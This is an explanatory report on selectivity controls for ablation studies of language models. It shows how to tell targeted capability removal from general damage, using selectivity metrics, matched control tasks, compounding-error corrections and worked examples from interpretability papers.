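# Selectivity controls for ablation studies of language models

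## What a selectivity control is and why an ablation needs one

A selectivity control is a comparison that tests whether an ablation removed one capability or damaged the whole network. In an ablation, researchers remove or neutralise a chosen part of a model's internal computation and then run the model. If the model gets worse at a task, they have reason to think the part contributes to that task. In interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained models, ablations of language models usually come with a claim such as "this part does multi-step reasoning" or "this part stores facts". A lower score on one task is consistent with such a claim, but also with the ablation having broken something the model needs for every task.

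### What an ablation removes

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each token position. This list is the residual stream, and every layer takes it as input and adds to it. Two kinds of component do the adding. Attention heads move information from one position to another, while multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which consist of many simple units or neurons, transform the information at a single position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after layer ℓ as a running sum, leaving out some rescaling steps:

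h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

Here h_0 encodes the input token, and Attn and MLP are the contributions of each layer's attention heads and MLP. Because these contributions are added together, a researcher can delete one head's term and keep the others in that layer. Later layers then compute on the altered sum, so the deletion affects their outputs too.

Single neurons make awkward targets, since one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Many studies therefore ablate directions. A direction is a vector in the space of a model's internal activations, and researchers often take it to encode a concept: the further the stream extends along the vector, the more strongly the concept is present. To remove a direction, the researcher projects it out. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, gives the usual formula for a direction ŵ of length one:

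h′ = h − (h · ŵ)ŵ

The dot product h · ŵ measures how far h extends along ŵ. Subtracting (h · ŵ)ŵ from h removes the component along ŵ and leaves the part of h at right angles to ŵ unchanged.

Information can survive the removal of a direction. Jiang's smallest example is a model that writes the same binary fact y twice, so that h = (y, y). Projecting out the first coordinate gives (0, y). A classifier that relied on the first coordinate now fails, but a newly trained one can recover y from the second. In the small sequence models that Jiang trained, newly trained classifiers came within 0.02 of their earlier accuracy in 58 of 60 runs after one direction was removed. Ablating the direction for X therefore doesn't show that the model no longer has X.

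A researcher who ablates a whole component also has to choose what replaces its output. Mechanistic Validity's *The Neuroscience Lens*, one page of an online framework for judging claims about the parts of a model, lists three options: zeros (zero ablation), the component's average output over a reference dataset (mean ablation), or its output on some other input (resample ablation). Zeros may be unlike anything the later layers met in training, in which case part of the damage comes from the unfamiliar input. The choice of method can change the result a lot. Mechanistic Validity's *Internal Validity* cites work by Miller, Chughtai and Saunders in which one circuit (a set of connected components) accounted for 87% of a behaviour under mean ablation and less than 50% under other methods.

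### Why one falling score proves little

Some parts of a language model are vital to all of its output. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) searched 21 models for the smallest set of neurons whose removal wrecks the model, and often found sets of fewer than ten. Zeroing five neurons in Llama-3-8B-Instruct raised its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token) on Wikipedia text from 10.88 to about 1.5 million. When they asked a 70-billion-parameter model about the capital of France, it gave "Paris" a probability of 0.74 with one critical neuron zeroed, 0.46 with two, and 0.000005 with three.

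Suppose a researcher looking for where the model stores geographical knowledge had ablated those three neurons and tested only questions about capitals. Accuracy would have fallen almost to zero, but that would not have been evidence about geography. Qin and colleagues were looking for the worst case, and a model that produces nonsense is easy to recognise. A milder ablation that lowers scores by ten or twenty points on every task is harder to notice if the study reports only one task.

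Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion I3* attributes this failure to hubs, which are components that many computations pass through. Removing a hub degrades almost any behavior, so a drop in one behavior doesn't show that the hub implements it.

The size of the drop in performance after an ablation is a poor guide to whether the model uses the removed information. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed grammatical information from BERT, an earlier language model, and measured how well it still predicted words. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property, such as part of speech, from the model's activations, projected out the directions it used, and repeated this until no classifier did better than always guessing the most common label. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions. For dependency labels, which mark the grammatical relation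 between words, the procedure removed 738 directions, and word prediction accuracy fell from 94.12% to 7.05%. Removing 738 random directions lowered it to 12.31%, a loss of 82 points compared with 87. For coarse part-of-speech tags, the procedure removed 264 directions and accuracy fell by 32 points, compared with 4.5 for random directions. This smaller drop is better evidence that the model uses the removed information, because removing random directions produced much less of it.

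Neuropsychologists faced a version of this problem with brain lesions, since a patient who fails a language test may do badly on every test. They addressed it by showing a dissociation, in which the damage impairs one function and spares another.

### The four cells

Elazar and colleagues compared two interventions on one task, whereas a dissociation compares two tasks under one intervention. Combining these comparisons gives a two-by-two table of interventions and tasks, and most selectivity controls for ablations fill in some or all of its cells.

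One side of the table lists the interventions. The study makes a claim about the effect of the targeted ablation. The control intervention is an ablation of similar size or strength, aimed at parts that the study does not claim to matter, such as random directions.

A multi-step task has an answer that requires at least one intermediate result found in neither the prompt nor the answer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) uses the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The answer is 8, and to reach it the model has to identify the animal as a spider, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. A coarse-ability task needs only broad recognition, classification or one-step recall. In sentiment classification, a common choice, the model reads a review such as "The plot dragged and the jokes fell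 flat" and labels it positive or negative. If the model can still do this after the ablation, it can still process a sentence and produce a sensible label.

Coarse-ability tasks have no settled name. Different researchers call them automatic, atomic, off-task or general-ability tasks, and these labels do not mean quite the same thing. For instance, an off-task measure is any measure other than the target, so it may involve as many steps as the target does.

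Here is an invented example, with accuracy in per cent.

| | Multi-step task | Coarse-ability task |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 80 | 90 |
| Targeted ablation | 35 (harm 45) | 84 (harm 6) |
| Control intervention | 68 (harm 12) | 83 (harm 7) |

Harm is the score without the intervention minus the score with it, in percentage points. The four harms are the four cells. Selectivity, S, is the harm to the multi-step task minus the harm to the coarse-ability task under the same intervention:

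S (targeted) = 45 − 6 = 39

S (control) = 12 − 7 = 5

Relative selectivity, R, is the first of these minus the second:

R = 39 − 5 = 34

An S near zero means that both tasks' scores fell by about the same amount, which is what general damage produces when the two tasks are equally easy to disturb. Often one task is easier to disturb, so general damage can also produce a large S. R corrects for this by subtracting the control S from the targeted S. If the control intervention had instead lowered the multi-step score by 38 points and the coarse-ability score by 4, the control S would be 34. The targeted S would still be 39, but R would be only 5. In that case the multi-step task breaks under almost any disturbance, and the targeted ablation has shown little beyond that.

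R depends only on the scores under intervention, because the unablated scores in the four harms cancel. In the table, the multi-step score is 33 points lower under the targeted ablation than under the control intervention (68 − 35), and the coarse-ability score is 1 point higher (83 − 84 = −1), so R is again 33 − (−1) = 34. A badly measured baseline therefore distorts S but does not affect R.

Some authors prefer a selectivity ratio, which is the harm to the target task divided by the harm to the control task at the same intervention strength. For the targeted ablation above, the ratio is 45 / 6 = 7.5. The ratio is unstable when the harm to the control task is small. If the coarse-ability task had lost 2 points instead of 6, the ratio would have tripled to 22.5, while S would have risen only from 39 to 43.

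The researcher has to decide which tasks the ablation should impair and which it should spare. The right choice may not be obvious. A model may need to make an inference before it can label a sarcastic review, and it may need no intermediate step to answer the question about webs if it has seen "spiders have eight legs" often enough. Gurnee and colleagues, who ablated a set of internal states that they call the J-space, acknowledge that it may not be obvious in advance which tasks depend on it. They suggest that one could define a task as automatic if the model can still do it after that ablation. This definition is workable, but a task labeled automatic in this way can't serve as a control for the same ablation, because it was given that label for being unaffected.

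### Three meanings of "selectivity"

From here on, selectivity means the effect of an intervention on tasks, as S and R measure it. The word has at least two other senses in the literature, and the best known comes from probing. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to test whether they predict some property, such as part of speech. But the probe may learn the task by itself, whatever the activations contain.

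In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) created a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag out of the 45 part-of-speech tags and keeping that tag fixed wherever the word occurred. Linguistic knowledge doesn't help with this task, so a probe can do well on it only by memorising each word's tag. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Two probes trained on activations from the language model ELMo had nearly equal accuracy on the real tags but very different selectivity. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0, while a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5.

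This quantity is a score for a probe, and measuring it removes nothing from the model. The probe should fail the control task, whereas an ablated model should pass a coarse-ability task. The method also has critics within probing. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that fixing one tag per word is unnatural. The word "love" would always have to be a noun or always a verb, and the best possible model would only memorise tags. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompting-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) still uses this sense of selectivity, reporting it as a probe's score minus that of a control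 probe.

Elazar and colleagues' use of "selectivity" adds to the confusion over the term, as they warn in a footnote. Their control gives the removed property back to BERT as an extra input and retrains the layer that predicts words. If performance recovers, they conclude that the loss of that property is enough to explain the damage. For coarse part-of-speech tags, accuracy returned to 97.26%. For dependency labels, it reached only 73.78%, compared with the original 94.12%, so the ablation had also removed other information.

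Selectivity also differs from specificity. In Mechanistic Validity, specificity is a property of the component, namely whether it serves the claimed computation or many computations at once. Selectivity, defined in *Criterion E3*, is a property of the intervention, which passes if it affects the target task more than another task at the same strength. This is close to the meaning of S. Specificity does not guarantee selectivity, because a crude intervention on a specialised component may still affect other tasks.

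The same experiment often has to serve for both, since one way to test specificity is to run the ablation on a second task and compare the results. The framework also gives an example that needs no second task, in which part of the activation space supposedly encodes whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. The researcher swaps that part between sentences and scores how reliably the model's behaviour changes to match. Scores of 0.48 for the subject's grammatical number and 0.04 for the object's would count as specific.

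The framework's specificity ratio divides proportional falls rather than falls in points. The invented ablation above lowered one score by 45 points from 80 and the other by 6 points from 90, so its specificity ratio is 0.563 / 0.067, or about 8.4, compared with a selectivity ratio of 7.5. According to the framework's May 2026 update, no known published circuit paper had reported a formal specificity ratio against a related task.

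## Choosing tasks that differ in the number of steps and little else

S and R both compare the harm to two tasks. If the tasks differ in subject matter as well as number of steps, either difference could produce a large S, and it is impossible to tell from the scores which one did. Researchers therefore have to address this problem when they choose the tasks. Ideally, a coarse-ability task would match the multi-step task in topic, wording, answer format, answer length and how often similar text appeared in the model's training data. Published studies vary widely in how closely they meet this ideal.

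### Broad benchmarks and perplexity

The easiest control task to find is a standard benchmark on another subject. *Math Neurosurgery* (Christ, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) used two such benchmarks to try to isolate the weights that pretrained models need for mathematics. Its method, MathNeuro, scores each weight's importance for a task by multiplying its absolute value by the strength of the activations it acts on. It selects the weights that score highest on mathematics problems, excludes any that also score highly on a non-mathematical task, and sets the remaining ones to zero.

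Christ and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, as the multi-step task and required the models to write out their working. The control tasks were RACE, which tests reading comprehension, and MMLU, which consists of exam questions from many subjects. In five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, ablation with MathNeuro removed nearly all GSM8K accuracy, while RACE and MMLU accuracy fell about as much as it did when the researchers zeroed the same number of random weights. In the smallest Llama model, MathNeuro removed fewer than 2% of the weights. When the researchers skipped the discarding step and zeroed all the top mathematics weights, the models failed at everything.

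These controls rule out the kind of general breakdown that Qin and colleagues caused by zeroing a few neurons. But MathNeuro spared the weights that mattered most for RACE or MMLU, so the selection itself favoured good scores on those benchmarks. Christ and colleagues therefore also tested eight tasks that were not used in the selection. Scores on the three mathematical tasks collapsed. Scores on three tests of everyday common sense mostly held up, as did perplexity on Wikipedia text. The remaining task, a dialogue test called MuTual, was uninformative because even the unfiltered ablation didn't lower its score, which suggests that the models had been guessing from the start.

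GSM8K and RACE differ in answer format as well as in mathematics. A model writes several sentences to answer a GSM8K problem but only picks an option in RACE. An ablation that damaged the writing of long answers would therefore lower GSM8K scores and spare RACE, whether or not it affected the model's mathematics. MathQA, one of the eight extra tasks, helps separate these explanations because it poses mathematical problems in multiple-choice format, and scores on it also fell. However, no non-mathematical task required a long written answer. Christ and colleagues read some outputs from the smallest Llama model and found that its answers to RACE and MMLU questions stayed coherent after the ablation, but its answer to a GSM8K problem did not. A model that had lost only its mathematical ability might be expected to write fluent working with mistakes in it.

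The opposite intervention, multiplying the selected weights by a factor slightly above 1, raised GSM8K accuracy by 3 to 6 points and left RACE and MMLU accuracy about the same. General damage can't explain an improvement, so this is good evidence that the weights matter for GSM8K in particular. It doesn't show whether they matter for the mathematics or for the style of answer.

A broad benchmark may also contain some of the capability the ablation targets. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an ablation of three types of attention head that appear to carry out logical deduction. Removing any one type lowered MMLU scores about as much as removing random heads. Removing all three lowered them much more than removing the same proportion of heads at random. The paper concludes that MMLU questions draw on deduction. That may be right, but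 the scores would be the same if the three types together included heads that the model needs for almost everything. MMLU scores can't distinguish these explanations, because nobody knows how many of the questions require deduction.

### A related task with a similar baseline

*Criterion E3 — Selectivity* recommends a control task much closer to the target. The control should have a different computational structure but be similar enough that a change of topic can't explain why the ablation spares it. The unablated model should also do about equally well on both tasks. The page suggests pairings among three tasks that interpretability researchers have studied heavily. The first is subject-verb agreement, such as choosing between "is" and "are". The second is indirect-object identification, in which the model completes "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".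 The third is greater-than, in which the model completes a range of years so that the end comes after the start. For a claim about subject-verb agreement, the page recommends greater-than as the control. It also asks researchers to justify their choice and report the scores on both tasks.

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) keeps the answer format constant across 46 tasks covering language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task uses pairs of nearly identical prompts with different correct answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16", and the model always answers by predicting the next token. Average accuracy in each domain was between 81% and 85%. Han and colleagues found the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most for each task and replaced their activations with those from the other prompt in the pair.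 This reduced accuracy by an average of 25.9% on other tasks from the same domain and 2.5% on tasks from other domains.

Every task had the same format, so format can't explain this gap. Vocabulary might, because social tasks mention people and feelings while physical tasks mention objects and materials. Han and colleagues checked this with GPT-2, an older model that can represent the meanings of such words but failed the reasoning tasks. Its most important neurons separated language from everything else but didn't separate the three kinds of reasoning. If vocabulary alone created the groups, GPT-2 should have shown them too.

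Han and colleagues compare subjects, and the validity framework calls for a different computational structure, so neither varies the number of steps. For a claim about multi-step reasoning, the control task should involve the same operations as the target, but fewer of them.

*Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) comes closer to varying the number of steps by comparing factual recall with linguistic puzzles. Disabling the components linked to reasoning lowered the puzzle score by 14% and the recall score by 3%. Disabling those linked to recall lowered the recall score by 15% and the puzzle score by 2%. A control ablation of equal size lowered both by 2%. If we treat these figures as percentage points, the reasoning ablation has an S of 11 and an R of 11. Each ablation mainly harmed a different task, so the results can't be explained by one task breaking more easily.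 But factual questions and linguistic puzzles also differ in topic and wording, so the components may respond to those differences rather than to the amount of reasoning.

### Reasoning and recall in pretrained models

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that separates reasoning from recall. They averaged a model's activations at the end of reasoning questions and subtracted the same average for recall questions. They then added a multiple α of the resulting vector to the residual stream. A positive α shifts the activations towards those for reasoning questions, and a negative α shifts them away.

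Hong and colleagues tested reasoning with GSM8K, its multilingual version, MGSM, and part of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. They tested recall with PopQA, which asks for facts about people and things, the humanities section of a Chinese exam collection, and the rest of MMLU-Pro. After tuning α on separate validation questions, they improved most scores. Llama 3 8B rose from 24.2% to 33.5% on the reasoning part of MMLU-Pro and from 41.1% to 48.3% on the recall part. It also rose from 49.0% to 53.1% on GSM8K and from 33.4% to 35.6% on PopQA.

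None of these gains measures selectivity, because the two kinds of task did not undergo the same intervention. Hong and colleagues used a positive α for reasoning tasks and a negative α for recall tasks. A later experiment is more useful because it varied α over the same range for GSM8K, the recall part of MMLU-Pro and GSM-Symbolic, which contains GSM8K problems with the numbers and other details changed. As α became more negative, GSM-Symbolic scores fell in all four models while scores on the recall questions rose. General damage should not raise any score, so the two tasks respond differently to the direction.

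It is less clear that the difference lies in the reasoning. Hong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate each MMLU-Pro question from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.5 as reasoning. Their instructions added 0.5 if the question contained numerical values and 0.3 for each calculation step. A question with numbers therefore needed only one calculation step to count as reasoning, while one without numbers needed two. The instructions also gave 0 to inference about the humanities. In one of their worked examples, a legal question scored 0.35 even though, according to the accompanying explanation, it required several steps of reasoning. GSM8K and MGSM consist entirely of arithmetic problems. The direction may therefore partly encode whether a question is quantitative.

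Three of the researchers rated 100 questions, and their average ratings correlated strongly with GPT-4o's, at 0.851. But they followed the same instructions as GPT-4o, so the agreement shows that GPT-4o applied the rules consistently, not that the rules distinguish reasoning from the presence of numbers. A better test would add recall questions full of dates and quantities, and reasoning questions without them.

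Training data may also affect S. GSM8K and GSM-Symbolic problems have the same templates, format and number of steps, yet Hong and colleagues found that suppressing the direction harmed performance more on GSM-Symbolic. Mild suppression (α = −0.05) even slightly improved GSM8K scores. The researchers suspect that the models had seen GSM8K problems during training and could partly answer them from memory. If so, comparing GSM-Symbolic with GSM8K would produce a positive S even though the problems nominally require the same number of steps.

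### Using the single steps as the control

If a task consists of two simpler ones, those simpler tasks make natural controls. Sheng and Fu (2026) built a set of tasks on this principle in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*. They trained transformers with about 416 million parameters to predict the next command in proofs written in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check.

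In one of the simplest problems, the model receives a proof h_p of p and a proof h_q of q, and has to prove "p and q". The correct command is `exact And.intro h_p h_q`. In a harder problem, it receives the same two proofs but has to prove "(p and q) or r", with no proof of r. It then has to choose the left side of the "or" and prove it, which gives `exact Or.inl (And.intro h_p h_q)`. Sheng and Fu call the single-rule tasks atomic and the others compositional. The four atomic tasks are "and", "or" proved from the left, "or" proved from the right, and restating something already proved. The five compositional tasks combine these rules. All problems use randomised names and include premises that the proof doesn't need, so their vocabulary, layout and answer format are much the same.

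For each task, Sheng and Fu extracted a circuit, here a set of attention outputs and MLP neurons that preserves the model's answers when everything else is mean-ablated. They use the term "bridge nodes" for the parts of a compositional task's circuit that are not in the circuits for its atomic tasks. The two training conditions with the largest compositional gains from reinforcement learning also had the largest shares of bridge nodes, although of these two, the condition with the larger gain had the smaller share.

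To test whether the model needs the bridge nodes, Sheng and Fu mean-ablated them and measured accuracy on 200 examples of the compositional task and 200 of each of its two atomic tasks. An answer counted as correct only if the model predicted every token correctly, given the correct tokens before it. Because there are two control tasks, their S uses the average of the two atomic harms:

S = Δ_C − ½(Δ_A1 + Δ_A2)

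The next table gives their results for one model, whose training kept 75% of the weights at zero before a final stage of reinforcement learning. Accuracy is in per cent. S is calculated from the scores after all the bridge nodes are removed. R compares smaller subsets of bridge and non-bridge nodes, with its 95% interval in brackets.

| Task | Goal | Compositional accuracy | Atomic accuracy after ablation | S, all bridge nodes | R, matched subsets |
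|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND-OR | (p ∧ q) ∨ r | 100.0 → 93.0 | 100.0 | 7.00 | −0.42 [−4.17, 3.50] |
| OR-AND | (p ∨ q) ∧ r | 99.5 → 94.0 | 99.5–100.0 | 5.25 | −11.17 [−15.33, −6.83] |
| AND-OR-AND | (p ∧ q) ∨ (r ∧ s) | 99.0 → 46.0 | 99.5–100.0 | 52.75 | 16.75 [11.92, 21.25] |
| NESTED-AND | (p ∧ q) ∧ r | 99.5 → 40.5 | 100.0 | 59.00 | 16.92 [12.08, 21.92] |
| NESTED-OR | (p ∨ q) ∨ r | 97.5 → 29.5 | 100.0 | 68.00 | 12.17 [8.33, 16.33] |

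In three of the five tasks, removing the bridge nodes cut the model's compositional accuracy by more than half, but the model still solved almost every atomic problem. It could therefore still apply the individual rules, read the problems, and write commands in the right format. This rules out far more alternative explanations for the drop than a good MMLU score could.

The pattern did not hold everywhere. Sheng and Fu tested four models on five tasks, and in 9 of the 20 combinations the compositional score fell by one point or less. In two others, both on the NESTED-AND task with models that had not undergone reinforcement learning, it fell from 99.5% to zero with no loss on the atomic tasks.

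Even this design doesn't automatically isolate the combining of steps, because errors compound. If damage lowers accuracy on each of two single steps from 100% to 90%, accuracy on a task that needs both will fall to about 81% when the errors are independent. S would then be 19 − 10 = 9, even though only the single steps were damaged. Compounding hardly matters in the table, where the atomic scores are all at least 99.5%. Two such steps would both succeed about 99% of the time, far above the model's 29.5% on NESTED-OR.

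Compositional answers are also longer, and one wrong token makes the whole answer wrong, but length alone can't explain the large falls in compositional scores. If an ablation made every part of an answer equally likely to go wrong, an atomic score of 99.5% on four-part answers would mean an error rate of about 0.13% per part. Ten-part answers would then still be right 98.8% of the time.

Brackets are harder to rule out as a confound. Of the tasks Sheng and Fu describe, only the compositional ones have bracketed goals, and their answers contain brackets too. Some bridge nodes could therefore be reading or writing brackets rather than combining rules. Atomic problems with unnecessary brackets, such as "(p) and (q)", would help test this.

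The compositional tasks are also a borderline case of what this report calls multi-step tasks, because the intermediate proof, `And.intro h_p h_q`, appears in the answer. The model still has to work out, without writing it down, which side of the "or" it can prove before it writes `Or.inl`. Its skill was also narrow, so the ablation did not remove a general ability to combine rules. Models trained in the same way averaged 95.79% on problems like those in training, but 0.42% on more deeply nested proofs and 2.92% when the goal came first in the prompt.

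Sheng and Fu also checked how much the tasks share. They kept only the circuits for a compositional task's own atomic tasks and ablated everything else. The circuits from the 75%-sparse models preserved 92.0% of the target predictions. Circuits for the wrong atomic tasks preserved 72.2%, and random sets of similar size and location preserved 33.2%. Much of each circuit therefore seems to handle something common to the whole family of tasks, probably its format. This is useful for a selectivity control, because an ablation that broke the shared part would lower the atomic scores as well.

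### When the control ablation does the damage

To calculate R, Sheng and Fu compared bridge nodes with the same number of non-bridge nodes of the same type, in the same layers and with similar scores from the circuit search. They warn that R can be positive even if ablating the bridge nodes did very little damage, because ablating the non-bridge nodes did so much.

The AND-OR-AND task in the table is a mild case. Removing 5,959 of the bridge nodes left compositional accuracy between 79.0% and 85.5% and atomic accuracy at 99.5% or more. Removing the same number of non-bridge nodes reduced all of these scores to zero. The control S was 99 − 100 = −1, and subtracting it made R one point larger than the S for the bridge nodes. The bridge ablation did have a selective effect, but it was compared with a model that failed both the compositional and atomic tests.

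In a model without sparse weights, the result is much more misleading. Its accuracy on NESTED-OR was 30.0% before the ablation and still 30.0% after Sheng and Fu removed every bridge node. R was nevertheless 70 points. A control ablation that reduces every score to zero gives exactly this figure. It costs the compositional task 30 points and the atomic tasks 100, so the control S is −70. If the targeted ablation does nothing, its S is 0, and

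R = 0 − (−70) = 70

In four more of the 20 combinations, removing all the bridge nodes left the compositional score unchanged, and the same arithmetic exactly reproduces the reported R values, which range from 14.5 to 46.5 points. The bootstrap intervals show only how precise each R is, so they don't reveal the problem. For the R of 70, the interval runs from 63.5 to 76.

The OR-AND task shows the opposite problem. After the non-bridge control ablation, the sparse model scored between 0% and 1% on the compositional task, but up to 41% on an atomic one. The control ablation therefore had a larger S than the bridge ablation, and R was −11.17, although removing the bridge nodes had harmed only the compositional task. R is hard to interpret in either direction once the control ablation has destroyed most of the model's performance, so Sheng and Fu report the underlying accuracies alongside it.

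### Answering with and without written working

A researcher can also keep the question the same and change how the model may answer it. With the earlier prompt about the animal that spins webs, a model that has to answer immediately must identify the spider internally. If it may write out its working, it can first write "The animal that spins webs is a spider" and then read the word "spider" from its own text, so each remaining step is simple.

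The immediate-answer and written-working versions of a question require the same facts and have the same final answer. If an ablation lowers accuracy on immediate answers but not on answers with written working, the model can't have lost the facts or failed to understand the question. The comparison is therefore useful for testing claims about reasoning inside the model.

Written working is longer than an immediate answer, so general damage would harm it more, whereas the claim predicts greater harm to immediate answers. If an ablation gave each token a 1% chance of being wrong, and any wrong token spoiled the answer, a one-token answer would be right 99% of the time and a 50-token answer about 61% of the time. The true gap would be smaller because models sometimes correct their mistakes. However, answering immediately is usually harder for the model, and a mild disturbance may reduce performance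 more on a harder task.

For a claim about written reasoning, the length difference has the opposite effect, because general damage would produce the same result that the claim predicts. Christ and colleagues tested GSM8K only with written working. Asking for immediate answers to the same problems would have helped show whether the ablation removed the ability to do arithmetic or the ability to write a long solution. Small models probably solve few GSM8K problems without written working, so this test would have needed easier ones.

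### Repairing a badly chosen pair

Suppose a researcher believes that certain attention heads carry out multi-step arithmetic. In the multi-step task, the model writes out its working for problems like "Maya buys 3 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 7. How many pencils does she have left?" The coarse-ability task is sentiment classification of film reviews. Suppose also that the ablation lowers accuracy from 80% to 40% on the problems and from 92% to 90% on the reviews, so S is 38.

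The heads might do multi-step arithmetic, but they might equally well represent numbers, perform single calculations or help the model to write long answers. Film reviews test none of these. The researcher can replace them with the two steps of the original problem:

- "Maya buys 3 boxes of 12 pencils. How many pencils does she have?"
- "Maya has 36 pencils and gives away 7. How many pencils does she have left?"

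Now every task involves numbers, pencils and a calculation. To equalise format and length, the researcher asks for only the final number in all three cases. The original problem still contains three numbers, while the new ones contain two. Adding one irrelevant number to the original and two to each of the others gives every prompt four numbers, and the model has to ignore at least one in each. The model may also have seen 3 × 12 far more often than 7 × 13, so the researcher can generate many versions with random numbers and build the single-step problems from the same numbers as the two-step ones.

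Suppose that on the new tasks the ablation lowers accuracy from 98% to 70% on the first step, from 97% to 72% on the second, and from 70% to 45% on the two-step problems. Accuracy falls by an average of 26.5 points on the single steps and by 25 on the two-step problems, so S is −1.5. The heads matter for arithmetic in general, and the original S of 38 came from comparing arithmetic with film reviews.

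The result could have supported the claim if the single-step scores had fallen only to 96% and 94%, which would have made S 22.5. Compounding errors would have explained little of that, because the chance of getting both steps right would have fallen only from about 95% to 90%. That would lower the two-step score from 70% to about 66%, well above the ablated model's 45%. Even then, the tasks would still differ in baseline accuracy, since the unablated model solves almost all the single-step problems but only 70% of the two-step ones.

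## Why general damage can look selective

Careful matching can remove differences in topic, wording and format between two tasks, but a multi-step task will always need more steps than its control, so errors compound more on it. Guessing, high baselines and using accuracy as the measure can all widen the gap.

### Errors compound over steps

The earlier two-step example of compounding extends to any number of steps. If a model gets each step right with probability q, independently of the others, and needs all k steps, then

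accuracy = q^k

If an ablation lowers q, the probability of getting a step right, from 0.99 to 0.90 on every step of every task, accuracy on a one-step task falls from 99% to 90%, a harm of 9 points. Accuracy on a five-step task falls from 95.1% to 59.0%, a harm of 36 points. S, the difference between the two harms, is 27 points and the selectivity ratio is 4, although the ablation damaged every step equally.

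Stronger general damage can produce a larger S. For a model that starts with perfect scores, S on these two tasks is q − q^5. It reaches a maximum of 53.5 points when q is about 0.67, which gives scores of 67% on one-step problems and 13% on five-step ones. With more damage S shrinks again, because the one-step score keeps falling while the five-step score is already close to zero. If the longer task has two steps instead of five, the maximum is 25 points.

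The remedy is to compare the logarithm of accuracy divided by the number of steps. If accuracy on a k-step task is q^k, its logarithm is k ln q, and dividing by k gives ln q for a task of any length.

| | One-step task | Five-step task |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.0% → 90.0% | 95.1% → 59.0% |
| Log accuracy | −0.010 → −0.105 | −0.050 → −0.527 |
| Fall in log accuracy | 0.095 | 0.477 |
| Fall per step | 0.095 | 0.095 |

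The falls per step are equal, so these scores are not evidence of selectivity. If the five-step score had dropped to 40%, the fall per step would have been 0.173, nearly twice that of the one-step task, and compounding alone would not have explained the drop.

Researchers often don't know how many steps a model takes, but they can work backwards from the scores to estimate how many it would need for compounding to explain the result. The invented ablation lowered a multi-step score from 80% to 35% and a coarse-ability score from 90% to 84%. Log accuracy fell by 0.827 and 0.069, a ratio of 12. Compounding could therefore explain the gap only if the multi-step task had about twelve times as many steps as the coarse-ability task, which is hard to believe for a question about a spider's legs.

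All of this assumes that steps fail independently, and often they won't. An ablation might make the model misread one prompt in eleven without affecting the others. The one-step score would still fall from 99% to 90%, but the five-step score would fall only from 95.1% to 86.5%, because all the steps in a misread problem fail together. The log remedy is too strict in this case and can miss extra damage to the five-step task. A five-step score of 70% would be far below the 86.5% expected from misreading alone, but the log score would fall by only 0.061 per step, compared with 0.095 for the one-step task.

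Differences between problems have a similar effect. If the ablated model gets every step right on half the problems and 80% of steps right on the other half, it averages 90% on single steps but 66% on five-step problems, compared with the 59% that q^5 predicts. Models that correct mistakes in their written working or remember the answer to a whole problem will also do better than q^5.

Accuracy can also fall below q^5 if a step is harder inside a long problem than on its own. A model that gets 90% of isolated steps right but 85% of the same steps in a chain of five will solve only 44% of the chains. An ablation could cause this by damaging the model's handling of long inputs in general. Accuracy per step would then fall more on the five-step task, and the log comparison would wrongly suggest that the ablation had specifically damaged multi-step reasoning.

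### Guessing hides some of the harm

Many coarse-ability tasks are multiple-choice. If a model guesses at random among four options whenever the ability fails, its accuracy is q + (1 − q)/4. When q falls from 0.99 to 0.90, accuracy falls from 99.25% to 92.5%, so the score shows only 6.75 of the 9 points of harm. In sentiment classification with two options, it shows only 4.5 points. If the five-step task requires a free-form answer, S rises from 27 to 29.3 with the four-choice control and to 31.6 with the two-choice control.

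Researchers can correct a score for guessing by subtracting the chance score c and dividing by 1 − c. For the four-choice task, (0.925 − 0.25) / 0.75 gives back 0.90. They should do this before taking logarithms. Otherwise, log accuracy on the four-choice task falls by only 0.070, and the five-step task's drop of 0.095 per step looks like selective harm. The correction assumes that the model guesses at random, which may be false if it tends to pick a particular option or can still rule one out.

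A control task can't show harm from an ablation if the model already scores at the bottom of the scale. The dialogue test in Christ and colleagues' study probably had this problem. The arithmetic questions that Huang (2026) used as a control for GPT-2 in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* also had it, because GPT-2 answered none of them correctly before any ablation.

### Easy tasks have room to absorb damage

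A model that answers 98% of questions correctly usually favors the correct answers by some margin, so an ablation can reduce that margin without changing many answers. The logit, or log odds, scale allows for this. The logit of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit. A fall of one logit divides the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7.

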